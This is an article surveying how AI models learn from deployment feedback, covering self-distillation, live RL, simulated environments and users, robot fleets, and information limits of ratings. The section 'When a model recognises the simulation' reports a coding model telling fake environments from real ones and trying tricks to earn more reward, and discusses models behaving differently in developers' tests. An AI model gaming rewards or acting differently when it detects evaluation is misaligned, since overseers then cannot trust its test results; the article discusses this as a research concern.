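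$$D=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{q(v)}, \qquad \nabla_\theta D=-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,A(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)$$

where $A(v)=\log q(v)-\log\pi_\theta(v)$. Training treats the teacher as fixed, so $q$ contributes nothing to the slope. Differentiating $\pi_\theta(v)$ inside the logarithm adds only the slope of $\sum_v\pi_\theta(v)$, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. Reducing the divergence is therefore the same, on average, as an ordinary RL update with the advantages in the table. The full sum also covers tokens that the model did not write. After "YES", these include the marker that ends an answer, which the complaint makes much more probable, so the update can raise it directly.

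Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which included about 50,000 user replies to answers. The models in training had not written those answers, so the data was off-policy, and the users never used the trained models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general requests, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. A 4-billion-parameter version gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Models can therefore learn something from ordinary follow-up messages without anyone labelling them. The paper's experiments on adapting to individual people used simulated users.

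The method relies on the model giving a better answer when the user's correction is in its context. If the correction doesn't improve the answer, the teacher's output contains no improvement for the model to learn.

### Writing a lesson before training on it

A single complaint about a short answer is easy to interpret, but the log of a long task contains failed attempts, tool output and accidents, and most of it is useless for the next task. Several methods therefore have a language model write down the lessons from the log before training begins.

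Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, developed one such method at Microsoft Research. It works in rounds:

1. The deployed model attempts a series of tasks, and the user's side sends the logs to the developer.
2. The model reads the logs one by one and adds general lessons to a growing list.
3. The developer puts this list into the context of a frozen copy of the model, the teacher.
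4. The student, which does not see the list, writes its next response from various points in the logged tasks. Training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The developer deploys the improved student, whose logs start the next round.

The student writes only one response from each logged point, so the developer doesn't need access to the user's software. The teacher's probabilities provide the target, so nobody has to define a reward.

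The experiments used two small text games rather than real users, and the models weren't told the rules. In one game, Sokoban, they had to push a single box to its target on a six-by-six grid. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved 7.5% of the puzzles before training, 18.2% with the lessons in its context, and 21.4% after training moved the lessons into its weights. With raw logs instead of lessons, it solved only 10.9% in context and 7.8% after training.

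In Frozen Lake, a smaller model had to cross a three-by-three grid with two holes. Its success rate rose from 7.3% to 31.1% after it learned from its own lessons, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a larger model, perhaps because those relied on skills it lacked. The improvement is large, but the trained model still failed on more than two thirds of the maps, and real work has many more rules to discover than either game.

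*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) provides separate evidence that a written lesson matters. In its method, the teacher receives the immediate result of each step, the final outcome, and a written diagnosis of the step. Compared with giving the teacher all three, giving it only the immediate result lowered the score by 4.5 points, while giving it only the diagnosis lowered it by only one point.

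Diagnosis is especially useful when a long task ends in a single success or failure. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model review the whole attempt and comment on each action, then compares the agent's action probabilities with and without the comment. In a toy world where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, this method needed about a hundredth as many attempts as simple averaging to estimate how much each action mattered. The language model's training presumably covered the fact that keys open doors, but it might cover much less of what matters in an unfamiliar company.

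### Combining scores and hints in a personal agent

Many user reactions contain no lesson, so *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both scores and lessons in the same update. The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, the open agent system, while people use it. The agent runs on the user's device and sends its requests to a server that hosts the model. The user's next message, or the output of the tool the agent just used, shows how the previous step went.

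A separate judge model reads this reaction and votes several times on whether the step was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority vote becomes the reward. The judge also decides whether the reaction contains a usable correction. "Thanks, looks good" does not, so it produces only a score. If the user writes that the agent should have checked the file first, the judge also turns this into a short hint, and the model with the hint in its context becomes the teacher. For each token, training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

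$$\mathcal{L}=w_{\text{score}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}+w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}$$

A poor hint can push the model towards text it would almost never produce, which makes training unstable. Wang and colleagues compare several candidate hints and choose the one for which the teacher's most likely next tokens overlap most with the student's. They also limit the effect of any single token on training. The judge and the training system run separately from the model that serves users, so users don't have to wait for an update.

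The main test simulated users from different professions, each with their own preferences. The model adapted to a user's preferences within about 10.3 sessions, which was more efficient than storing memories or revising the agent's written skills. This is relevant to the dispute over whether notes are enough, but simulated users are easier to learn from than people because they don't change their minds halfway through a project or leave without giving a reason.

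Hints can also contain facts that the student can't know. If a developer's complaint names her firm's query library, the teacher will use that name, but the student can't work it out from her next request. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) deals with this by keeping a written list of hypotheses about the user and showing it to both teacher and student, while only the teacher sees the user's next message. The student can then learn how to act on the list without having to memorise it.

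### Learning when each situation occurs only once

A firm with a few dozen agents can't use its data once and then collect more, as Cursor can, so it has to learn more from each attempt. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", does this with a replay buffer, a store of recent attempts that training can use several times. The updates change only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, and the server loads each new version while the agent continues to work.

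Reused attempts become off-policy, and the system corrects for this with a ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the model gave to response $y$ in context $x$ when it wrote the response, and the numerator is the probability it gives now. If a good response had a probability of 0.2 and now has 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. Training stops rewarding further increases once the ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2. This prevents repeated updates from reinforcing the same old success too much, but old data is still less useful than new data. With one of the RL methods tested, performance improved when attempts stayed in the buffer for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable when they stayed for longer. Training with self-distillation remained stable when they stayed for 50.

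Fallah and colleagues tested the system in 100 simulated conversations. The model had to follow a set of complex rules while a second model, playing a hostile user, tried to make it break them and changed tactics as the first model improved. A program checked whether the first model had followed the rules. Without training, it passed 27.2% of the time. Adding earlier examples to its context lowered this to 24.1%. Two standard RL methods reached 43.9% and 49.0%, and self-distillation reached 75.2%.

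The 75.2% covers all the scenarios at the end of the run, including those used in training. On scenarios the model had not yet seen, self-distillation averaged 61.2% and examples in context averaged 28.3%, so the advantage was not just memorisation. The comparison is still a weak test of whether notes can replace weight updates, because it used earlier examples rather than well-written lessons and a small model with 8 billion weights. The experiment also had a dependable checker, which most live conversations lack.

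### Learning from what programmers and shoppers finally chose

Some of the best evidence from real users comes from a Tencent study that didn't use RL. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code developers ended up with. When the model makes a suggestion, the system marks the code just before and just after the cursor. It then tracks what is between these two pieces of code while the developer accepts, changes or ignores the suggestion. Once the developer moves to another file or alters the surrounding code, the system takes whatever is between them as the right answer. A language model cuts this down to a suggestion of reasonable length, and other checks remove broken code, passwords and personal data.

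The update is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the code the developer kept. The main training set had 50,000 such samples from a product with over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. Over five months, the share of suggestions users accepted rose from 25.7%, the rate for a model trained only on conventional data, to 35.7%. Among external users, it rose from 25.01% to 37.55%.

The Tencent model doesn't seem to have raised its acceptance rate by suggesting only obvious code, because the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.05% to 40.58% outside it. Tab's published figures, by contrast, suggest that its users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The Tencent team spent the five months refining how it extracted, rewrote, checked and mixed the data, so the model did not improve through use alone. The team also admits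 that the final code may be a quick workaround. The results show that real use contains valuable training data, which periodic retraining can exploit without a live loop.

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses real customer logs from JD.com, a Chinese online shop. Its method, LOFA, first applies RL to 6,303 shopping sessions that ended in a purchase. The model ranks products for the logged request, and the reward depends on where it ranks the product the customer bought. The reward is 1 for first place, about 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third, while a badly formatted answer gets −1. Because the log already contains the purchase, the model can attempt the same request five times and compare the results, which would be impossible with a live customer.

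The next stage, self-distillation, used 7,437 examples. A language model filters out customers' follow-up messages that merely change the subject. For the rest, it generates an explanation of what was wrong with the agent's previous answer. Only the teacher, not the student, is given the message and the explanation.

The trained model ranked the purchased product first in 42.1% of test sessions, compared with 26.8% for the untrained Qwen3 model. RL alone reached 41.1%. The share of new answers that dealt with problems customers had raised, as judged by another language model, rose from about 55% to 60%. All the tests used old logs, so nobody knows whether customers would have bought more. Purchases are also an imperfect standard for judging rankings, since customers mostly choose from what an agent shows them.

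One published example casts doubt on the judge. A customer wanted an outfit delivered the same day, and the original agent offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model recommended some of the same brands and added a note that 30-minute express delivery was available only for products JD.com sells itself. The judge accepted this as a solution, although the original answer had marked sets from two of those brands for next-day delivery.

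## What simulations miss and what live settings cannot offer

The JD.com model could try each logged shopping request several times, but customers never saw those answers, so nobody knows how they would have replied. Most kinds of work involve the same trade-off between simulation, where the model can always try again, and live use, where the people and the consequences are real.

| | Simulated environment | Live deployment |
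|---|---|---|
| Realism | Good for software, weaker for people and physical contact | Complete, but only for the tasks users already bring |
| Starting again | From an identical state, at any time | Rarely possible |
| Parallel attempts | Thousands at the same task | Thousands at different tasks |
| Speed | Limited by computing power | Limited by how fast users react or machines move |
| Cost | Building the environment, then computing | Collecting and interpreting reactions |
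| Reward | Exact if a program can check the result, otherwise a guess | Real consequences, but often late, noisy or missing |
| Harm from errors | None outside the sandbox | Falls on users and others |
| Rare cases | Easy to repeat, if a developer has thought of them | Turn up unplanned, but seldom |

### How developers build a simulated environment

An environment needs a task, a sandbox that keeps the model's actions from affecting anything outside, tools for acting in it, and a checker that scores the result. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) explains that developers can produce all four almost automatically for coding, and gives the example of SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks. Its developers started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 open projects and kept those that solved a clearly described problem and included tests. A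 language model generated installation instructions from each project's files. The developers then ran the tests with and without the human programmer's fix. They accepted a task only if at least one test failed without the fix, every failing test passed with it, and no passing test began to fail. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original changes.

Developers can get more tasks by deliberately breaking working code, for instance by asking a language model to add a subtle error to a function. Tasks based on real fixes are more realistic, but invented bugs can cover every part of a program. Kourabi and Patel expect the leading AI companies to use both.

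No archive of ready-made tests exists for shopping or office work, so specialised firms copy websites and sell the copies to AI developers. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. They put the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and wrote that OpenAI had bought hundreds. At that price, 300 would cost $6 million, and a developer can reuse them for later models. Hiring experts to define good work appears to cost far more. Accountants, doctors and lawyers design tasks, write model solutions and decide what earns a reward. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Surge, which supplies such experts, has annual revenue of around $1 billion. These figures are analysts' estimates, and Surge's revenue includes other kinds of data work.

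### How Composer 2's training copies the product

Cursor can reproduce its own product more faithfully than an outside firm could. According to its report on Composer 2, Cursor trains the model with the same tools and surrounding software that users have. Some of these tools, such as searching code by meaning, depend on Cursor's servers, so the company runs a second copy of its server software just for training. It also controls internet traffic without special settings inside the virtual machines, so that the connection resembles a user's.

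Cursor deliberately makes training differ from the real product in a few ways. It sometimes checks the model's tool calls more strictly than in production, to teach precision, or removes a tool. It can also save a machine's files and memory mid-attempt and resume from there later. The model attempts each task several times, but Cursor never trains on the same task twice.

Real requests are vaguer than those in public tests. In CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, the median task description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public tests it examined. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, versus 7 to 10 in those tests. Composer 2 scores 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model Cursor started from. The gain came from further pretraining on code and from simulated RL. By comparison, live training of Composer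 1.5 improved Cursor's measures of user satisfaction by 2 to 3%. The models and measures differ, so these results can't be used to compare the methods' efficiency, but they give no reason to think live feedback has replaced simulation as the main source of Composer's skill.

### Simulated users make the work too easy

Developers usually simulate a user by giving a language model a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes, and asking it to play the customer. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) pointed out that few researchers had compared these simulated users directly with people.

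*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles airline and retail customers. The same agent faced the same 165 tasks with customers played by 451 people and by 31 language models. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

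The simulated customers were wordier, more polite and quicker to supply every detail. GPT-4o wrote a short message in 1% of its turns, and people did so in 29%. For each such habit, Zhou and colleagues calculated how closely the simulator's rate $M$ matched the human rate $H$:

$$\text{Dice}=100\cdot\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, for a similarity score of about 48 out of 100. Zhou and colleagues combined the behaviour scores with scores for how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other in the same way.

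The obvious remedies did not work well. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour still fell short. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a more realistic prompt for GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on a set of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They also cite a 2025 finding by Naous and colleagues that better assistants do not make better simulated users.

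The automatic checker's results also differed from people's judgments. The checker compares the final state of the company's database with the expected one. Of the conversations it marked as failures, the human participants judged 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The checker may still have been right in some of these cases, because a customer may be happy with a refund that company policy forbids. Some of the test's tasks also have known faults. Even so, an agent trained with the checker's result as its only reward learns little about what customers think of the service.

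The participants in this experiment were playing a role too. They had no flight to miss and no money at stake, so real customers may differ from the simulators even more than they did. The experiment also covered only customer service, and programmers may be easier or harder to imitate.

An inaccurate simulator does more damage in training than in testing, because RL reinforces whatever earns reward in it. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) describes a tutor trained with a model that plays a beginner in linear algebra. The simulated beginner understands every explanation at once, so the tutor earns the same reward for bad explanations as for good ones and never learns to explain well. A simulated patient recites all its symptoms, so a medical agent doesn't learn to ask about them. A simulated shopper accepts the first decent espresso machine because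 it will never have to use it. Lin and Tomlin report no training experiment, but the reasoning follows from how RL updates a model. They suggest that a simulator may only need to reproduce the behaviour that matters for the task, such as a student's typical misunderstandings, rather than imitate a person completely.

### When a model recognises the simulation

Even an accurate simulation can fail if the model notices that it is simulated. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that might earn a better reward. This is one reason Cursor imitates users' computers so closely. Cassano gives no figures, so we don't know how often the model does this or how much it affects the finished model.

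A model that recognises simulated tasks and behaves differently in them can score well in training through behaviour that would never help a user, and the developer may not notice until after release. Training on live sessions avoids this problem because the model learns in the same setting where it is used. But it doesn't make the developer's tests more realistic. Cursor still runs each live-trained version through simulated tasks before releasing it, and a model that recognises those tasks could behave differently in them.

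### What a single failure leaves open

Suppose a coding agent tries to fix a bug eight times from the same starting state and succeeds twice. Those two attempts score above the average, so the update favours whatever they did differently, such as reproducing the bug before editing the code.

Now suppose a user asks for the fix once and the agent fails. If it would normally succeed at this task 5% of the time, the result is only 0.05 below expectation, and there is little to learn from it. If it would normally succeed 90% of the time, the result is 0.9 below expectation, and the agent probably made a bad choice. The reward is 0 in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from it which one applies.

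After a live failure, it is also unclear which of the agent's actions caused it. In a sandbox, the developer can find out by restarting the task from different points. If four of eight attempts succeed when they continue from just before the agent's twentieth action, and none succeed from just after it, that action was very likely the mistake. A live task can't be restarted this way, because the email has gone out or the customer has left. The ability to restart is the practical side of what Dwarkesh Patel calls grindability.

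Three techniques make up for part of the loss.

- **Value estimates.** A value network trained on earlier attempts can reveal a bad action through a sudden drop in its prediction, with no need to repeat the task. The prediction is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where the agent has the most to learn.
- **Replay in a sandbox.** Rebuilding a logged task brings back the resets, most easily for code. But once the new attempt departs from the logged one, the user's recorded replies no longer fit, and a simulated user has to take over.
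- **Learned world models.** The agent practises on a world model's predictions. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends this for screening out actions that are likely to cause a collision or a spill. It warns that an agent can also learn to exploit the network's errors, so developers still have to measure real outcomes.

Whether these techniques are enough depends on the setting. According to *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), deep RL has mostly succeeded where the agent could practise extensively, in the real setting or an accurate simulator, and where the setting changed little afterwards. One of the paper's examples is an agent that beat champion drivers at the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained entirely in simulation and stopped learning before it raced. The races also took place in the game, so conditions hardly differed from those in training. At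 the other extreme are phone apps that learn when to send someone a health reminder. An app has few chances to experiment with each user, and a user who gets annoyed may delete it, after which the system learns nothing more from them.

### Robots that practise on real objects

Robotics is a good test of learning from real experience because simulation is weaker there than in coding. *$\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained a model on its robots' own attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

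A robot can't learn simply by copying what it did before, because it would repeat its mistakes, as Physical Intelligence explains on its website. The company's method, RECAP, deals with this in three steps:

1. The robots attempt the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until success.
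3. The model trains on all the data, good and bad, but each action carries a label that says whether it improved the robot's prospects. At work, the model always receives the label "positive", so it produces the kind of action that went with that label in training.

The label depends on the advantage over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

The reward $r_k$ is −1 for each step before the end, so faster attempts earn more, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. $V(o_t)$ is the value network's prediction from what the robot observes at time $t$. For an attempt that is going well, it is roughly minus the number of steps left. Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps. If it predicts 70 after the next ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = +20, and the robot has gained time. If it predicts 120 because the shirt has slipped, the advantage is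 −10 − 120 + 100 = −30. An action gets the positive label if its advantage is above a threshold for the task. The value network replaces the eight attempts from one starting state, because a robot could never crumple a shirt exactly the same way again.

RECAP more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items completed per hour and roughly halved the failures, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. RECAP needed little data by the standards of language models. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised output by 50%. For boxes, each round consisted of 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with corrections. Output fell after the first round and reached twice its original level after the second. In another test, the company used two rounds of 600 attempts to train the robot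 not to fold a shirt with its collar facing down, and it then succeeded 97% of the time.

All of this depended on extensive earlier training, including tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and on people who judged each attempt, corrected mistakes and set up the next one. The robots also learned in batches, restarting from the pretrained model each time to avoid drift. The experiment is strong evidence that practice on real objects can improve a capable robot, but weaker evidence that robots can learn from customers, who will not usually reset a task so the robot can try again.

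Work in 2026 extended the approach. ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills* reports that Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.7, also learned from episodes that robots had collected on their own. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapted RECAP to humanoid robots for shops. In the largest experiment, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots shared one model and pooled their attempts at a task.

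Its method uses failures to decide what the model should practise. When a robot fails, the system takes about three seconds from just before the failure and searches all the robots' successful attempts for the ten most similar moments. The model then trains more often on what the robots did in those moments. Because these attempts passed through nearly the same state, they partly replace the missing reset.

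The success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3% after training with 96 robots. This was measured in 120 trials on two robots that had taken no part in the training. With 16 robots, the rate reached 86.7%, and with eight, the model performed worse than before. Larger fleets also collected more data, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of many different robots from the benefit of more attempts. The choice of data also mattered a great deal. When 16 robots trained on all their successes equally, the success rate fell to 64.2%.

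The paper's own version of RECAP reached only 75.0% on this task, but it had one round of training, and the first round in Physical Intelligence's box experiment had also made output worse. Human supervision still accounted for most of the improvement. Across the study's five tasks, the average success rate rose from 36.3% to 81.0% while people were correcting the robots, and then to 97.3% through the robots' own experience. People continued to judge every attempt and reset the scene.

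### Rebuilding simulations from real use

In software, developers can rebuild logged tasks as simulations after every release, so they can use live experience and still reset the task. Kourabi and Patel think that carefully selected user data allows Cursor and its competitor Windsurf to train competitive models without the resources of a large laboratory. They argue that Google has a further advantage because it owns programs such as Docs and Sheets and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them.

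Simulated users could improve in the same way. Zhou and colleagues suggest using one set of human conversations to improve the simulator, then testing it against different people and tasks. They would still use simulation to compare agents broadly, but would have people repeat a smaller sample of easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank differently with people, the developer knows the simulated results were misleading.

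A simulation built from logs contains only what users have tried. People soon stop giving an agent work it does badly, so the logs will have few examples of the tasks where it most needs practice. Developers would have to invent those tasks or persuade users to keep trying them.

None of these studies trains the same model with equal effort on simulated and live experience, so they don't show which teaches more. In coding, simulation works well enough that live feedback has so far added only small improvements. For robots, a few hundred real attempts can make a large difference if people judge them and reset the scene. The case for live learning should be strongest in work with people, where simulated users are least convincing. The 14-point gap on τ-bench shows that simulated users can make an agent look better than it is, but nobody has yet shown that training on real customers would close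 that gap.

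## How much deployment data can teach

Training on customer sessions can close a gap only as fast as the sessions supply information about it. AI services now process far more text in a day than developers use to pretrain a model, but most of it is old material that the computers process repeatedly. The volume that supporters of live learning often cite is therefore a poor measure of how much a model could learn.

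### More tokens in a day than in a training corpus

In May 2026, Google said its consumer and developer products together process over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or roughly 105 trillion a day, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reports a later figure, which covers only the interfaces that let other software use Google's models. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said with the third-quarter results that this traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. That is more than four times the rate a year earlier.

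ByteDance reports even more for its Doubao models, over 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, which is 1,500 times as many as in May 2024 (李, 2026, *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*). Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) gives the official count for all of China in late March as only 140 trillion a day. A few days later, ByteDance claimed 120 trillion for Doubao alone, so either ByteDance handled most of the country's AI use or the two figures were counted differently. A later headline in 证券时报, *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, puts the national total above 500 trillion a day.

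Developers rarely disclose how much text they use for pretraining. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3. Doubao processes 180 trillion tokens a day, which equals the Llama 3 total every two hours and the Qwen3 total about every five.

Ronak Malde (2026), whose company Trajectory sells tools for learning from live use, said in the conference talk *Scaling up Continual Learning* that AI services use hundreds of trillions of tokens a day. He gave no source and didn't specify which services he meant. The total is an estimate, but it is plausible, since Google and ByteDance alone use nearly 300 trillion between them.

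Official statistics that count data in bytes are even harder to interpret. Tang (2026), in *China's data production hits 52.26 zettabytes in 2025*, reports that in 2025, for the first time, China used more data to run AI models than to train them (101 exabytes against 98). Dividing the 101 exabytes by the year's 21.1 quadrillion tokens gives about 4,800 bytes per token, while a token of English text takes up about four bytes. The byte count must therefore include a lot of data other than text, such as video, or material that never became tokens.

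### Why most of the tokens are not new

An agent's model reads the whole record of a task at every step. Suppose a coding agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and takes 100 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens of its own writing and tool output. It reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 11,000 at the second and 109,000 at the last, for a total of 5.95 million across all 100 steps. The finished record is 110,000 tokens long. A provider that counts everything the model reads at every step would therefore report about 54 times as many tokens as the record contains.

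Much of the record is also repetitive. The same instructions appear in thousands of other sessions, and the agent may open the same file several times. If the user typed 500 tokens, those are about one in every 12,000 tokens of the reported total.

The model also wrote a large part of the record. Training it on all its own answers, without selecting among them, would teach it nothing on average, because it already produces each answer as often as it predicts. Its answers become useful for training only when something outside the model, such as a test result or a complaint, separates the good ones from the bad.

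People write only a small part of the text in deployment data. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman, dezvăluire din interiorul OpenAI* reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the heaviest user inside the company uses about 100 billion tokens a month. Someone typing 60 words a minute, day and night, would produce about 3.5 million tokens in that time, so at most one in 29,000 of the user's tokens could be their own typing.

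The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* raised a similar objection to an earlier Google figure, arguing that the token count mostly reflects computing effort and grows faster than actual use. For instance, a model that reasons for longer before answering uses more tokens even if it has no more users.

The new material is in the documents and corrections that users supply, the output of tools, and the outcomes of the work. How much of it reaches the weights depends on the training method, and the most common method uses very little.

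### The limit on a pass or fail

Information theory measures how much an outcome tells an observer by how unexpected it was. An outcome with probability $q$ provides $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a fair coin toss provides one bit and a near certainty provides almost none. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$, the average information in a pass/fail reward is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

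The average information per attempt is highest, at one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, each success provides 6.6 bits and each failure about 0.015 bits, for an average of 0.08 bits. The average is the same at a success rate of 99%, so the model learns as little from tasks that are far too easy as from tasks that are far too hard.

A finer scale raises the limit only slightly. Malde compares a single reward to a mark of 87 out of 100 on an essay returned without comments. There are 101 possible marks, so the mark provides at most 6.7 bits, and the student still doesn't know which paragraph was weak.

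A model gets at most one bit from an attempt, whether it writes 100 tokens or works through a million. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that pretraining checks the model against a known answer at every token, while in RL the model has to produce a whole chain of reasoning before it receives one reward. He estimated that RL therefore reduces the information a model can learn from in an hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. The problem gets worse as tasks grow longer, and supporters of live learning most want to use it for long tasks.

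Dwarkesh Patel argued in a post of his own that RL is also least informative when the model is worst at a task. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time. If training shows it the answer, it learns $-\log_2 0.01$, or 6.6 bits. If it guesses and then receives a grade, it learns 0.08 bits on average, about 80 times less. This compounds the problem Ord described, so a long and difficult task provides a small fraction of a bit for a very large amount of work.

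In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines reached a similar conclusion while studying when developers can train a small adapter and leave the model's own weights unchanged. An adapter can hold only so much information, so it should do worse than full training when the data contains more than that. In RL, they argued, the advantage provides only about one bit per attempt. About 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore provide at most 320,000 bits, while even the smallest adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has around three million weights. In their experiments, adapters this small did as well as full training in RL. The result fits the theory, but it would also make sense if RL mainly strengthened abilities the model already had.

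Live feedback usually provides much less than the limit because user reactions are so noisy. Take again a style of editing that might raise the share of edits users keep from 50% to 51%, and suppose it is equally likely to make no difference. A single reaction is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, so it contains nearly one bit. But nearly all of that bit concerns the user's circumstances. The part that concerns the style is

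$$I=H\!\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p_1)+H(p_2)}{2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two possible rates. For 50% and 51%, this comes to 0.00007 bits, so the developer needs at least 14,000 reactions to settle the question. If the better style would raise the rate to 80%, each reaction provides 0.07 bits and about 14 could be enough. The information grows roughly with the square of the difference. Live feedback can therefore expose a glaring fault quickly but takes a very long time to confirm a small improvement.

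### A billion sessions a day

Suppose a provider serves a billion sessions a day and users rate every one as a success or a failure. Each rating provides at most one bit, so the ratings provide at most $10^9$ bits a day. If a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens provides one useful bit per token, or $1.5\times10^{13}$ bits in all, it would take at least 15,000 days of ratings, about 41 years, to provide as much.

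If each session instead provided 100 bits of usable written correction, the provider would need only 150 days. Other assumptions give very different results:

| What the sessions provide | Bits a day | Days to match the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of every session, with 50% success | $10^9$ | 15,000 |
| A rating of every session, with 1% success | $8\times10^7$ | about 186,000 |
| A rating of one session in 100, with 50% success | $10^7$ | 1.5 million |
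| 100 bits of correction in every session | $10^{11}$ | 150 |
| 100 bits of correction in one session in 100 | $10^9$ | 15,000 |

The assumption of 100 bits per session is generous. If a written correction is as informative per token as the corpus, it must be 100 tokens long, or about 75 words, to provide 100 bits. Most people who are happy with an answer write nothing, and unhappy ones often write a few words or leave. The example also assumes that every correction is new. If a million users complain that the model writes too many comments in its code, the provider learns only one thing from all their corrections.

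The figure for the corpus may be too high as well. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores each weight in 16 bits, so the whole model takes up $1.12\times10^{12}$ bits. That is 0.075 bits for each token of its training data, so the model can't have kept a full bit from every token. If we count only what fits into the weights, the ratings would need about 1,120 days, or three years, to supply as many bits.

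Patel uses the same figure to compare training with learning in context. Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, 35 million times the 0.075 bits. This is a fair comparison of memory but not of information, because identifying one token in a vocabulary of 65,000 takes at most 16 bits, however much space the model needs to process it. Models do learn much faster from their context than from training, but the ratio exaggerates the difference.

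The amount of information in self-distillation's feedback is also easy to overestimate. At every position in an attempt, the teacher gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens comes with 650 million numbers. Malde contrasts this dense feedback with the single reward of ordinary RL. But the teacher is the same model with a hint in its context, so all 650 million numbers follow from the hint, the record of the attempt and what the model already knew. Self-distillation makes much better use of a user's correction than reducing it to a score would, but it can't teach the model more about the user's firm than the correction and the record contain.

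Malde's own results suggest that spreading a hint over a long attempt can also do harm. In his company's experiments, training became unstable at around 120 billion parameters when attempts included 50 to 100 tool calls. The model kept diverging from the teacher's preferred path, and the teacher's feedback pushed it back at every position. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "but" became more common until the model's output contained more hesitation than work on the task. Malde's remedy is to give less weight to steps where teacher and student disagree strongly, so the system learns less from some of its feedback. He says a 120-billion-parameter model trained with such remedies beat one trained with ordinary RL on a test of long office tasks, but he gives no scores.

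### Why some bits are worth more than others

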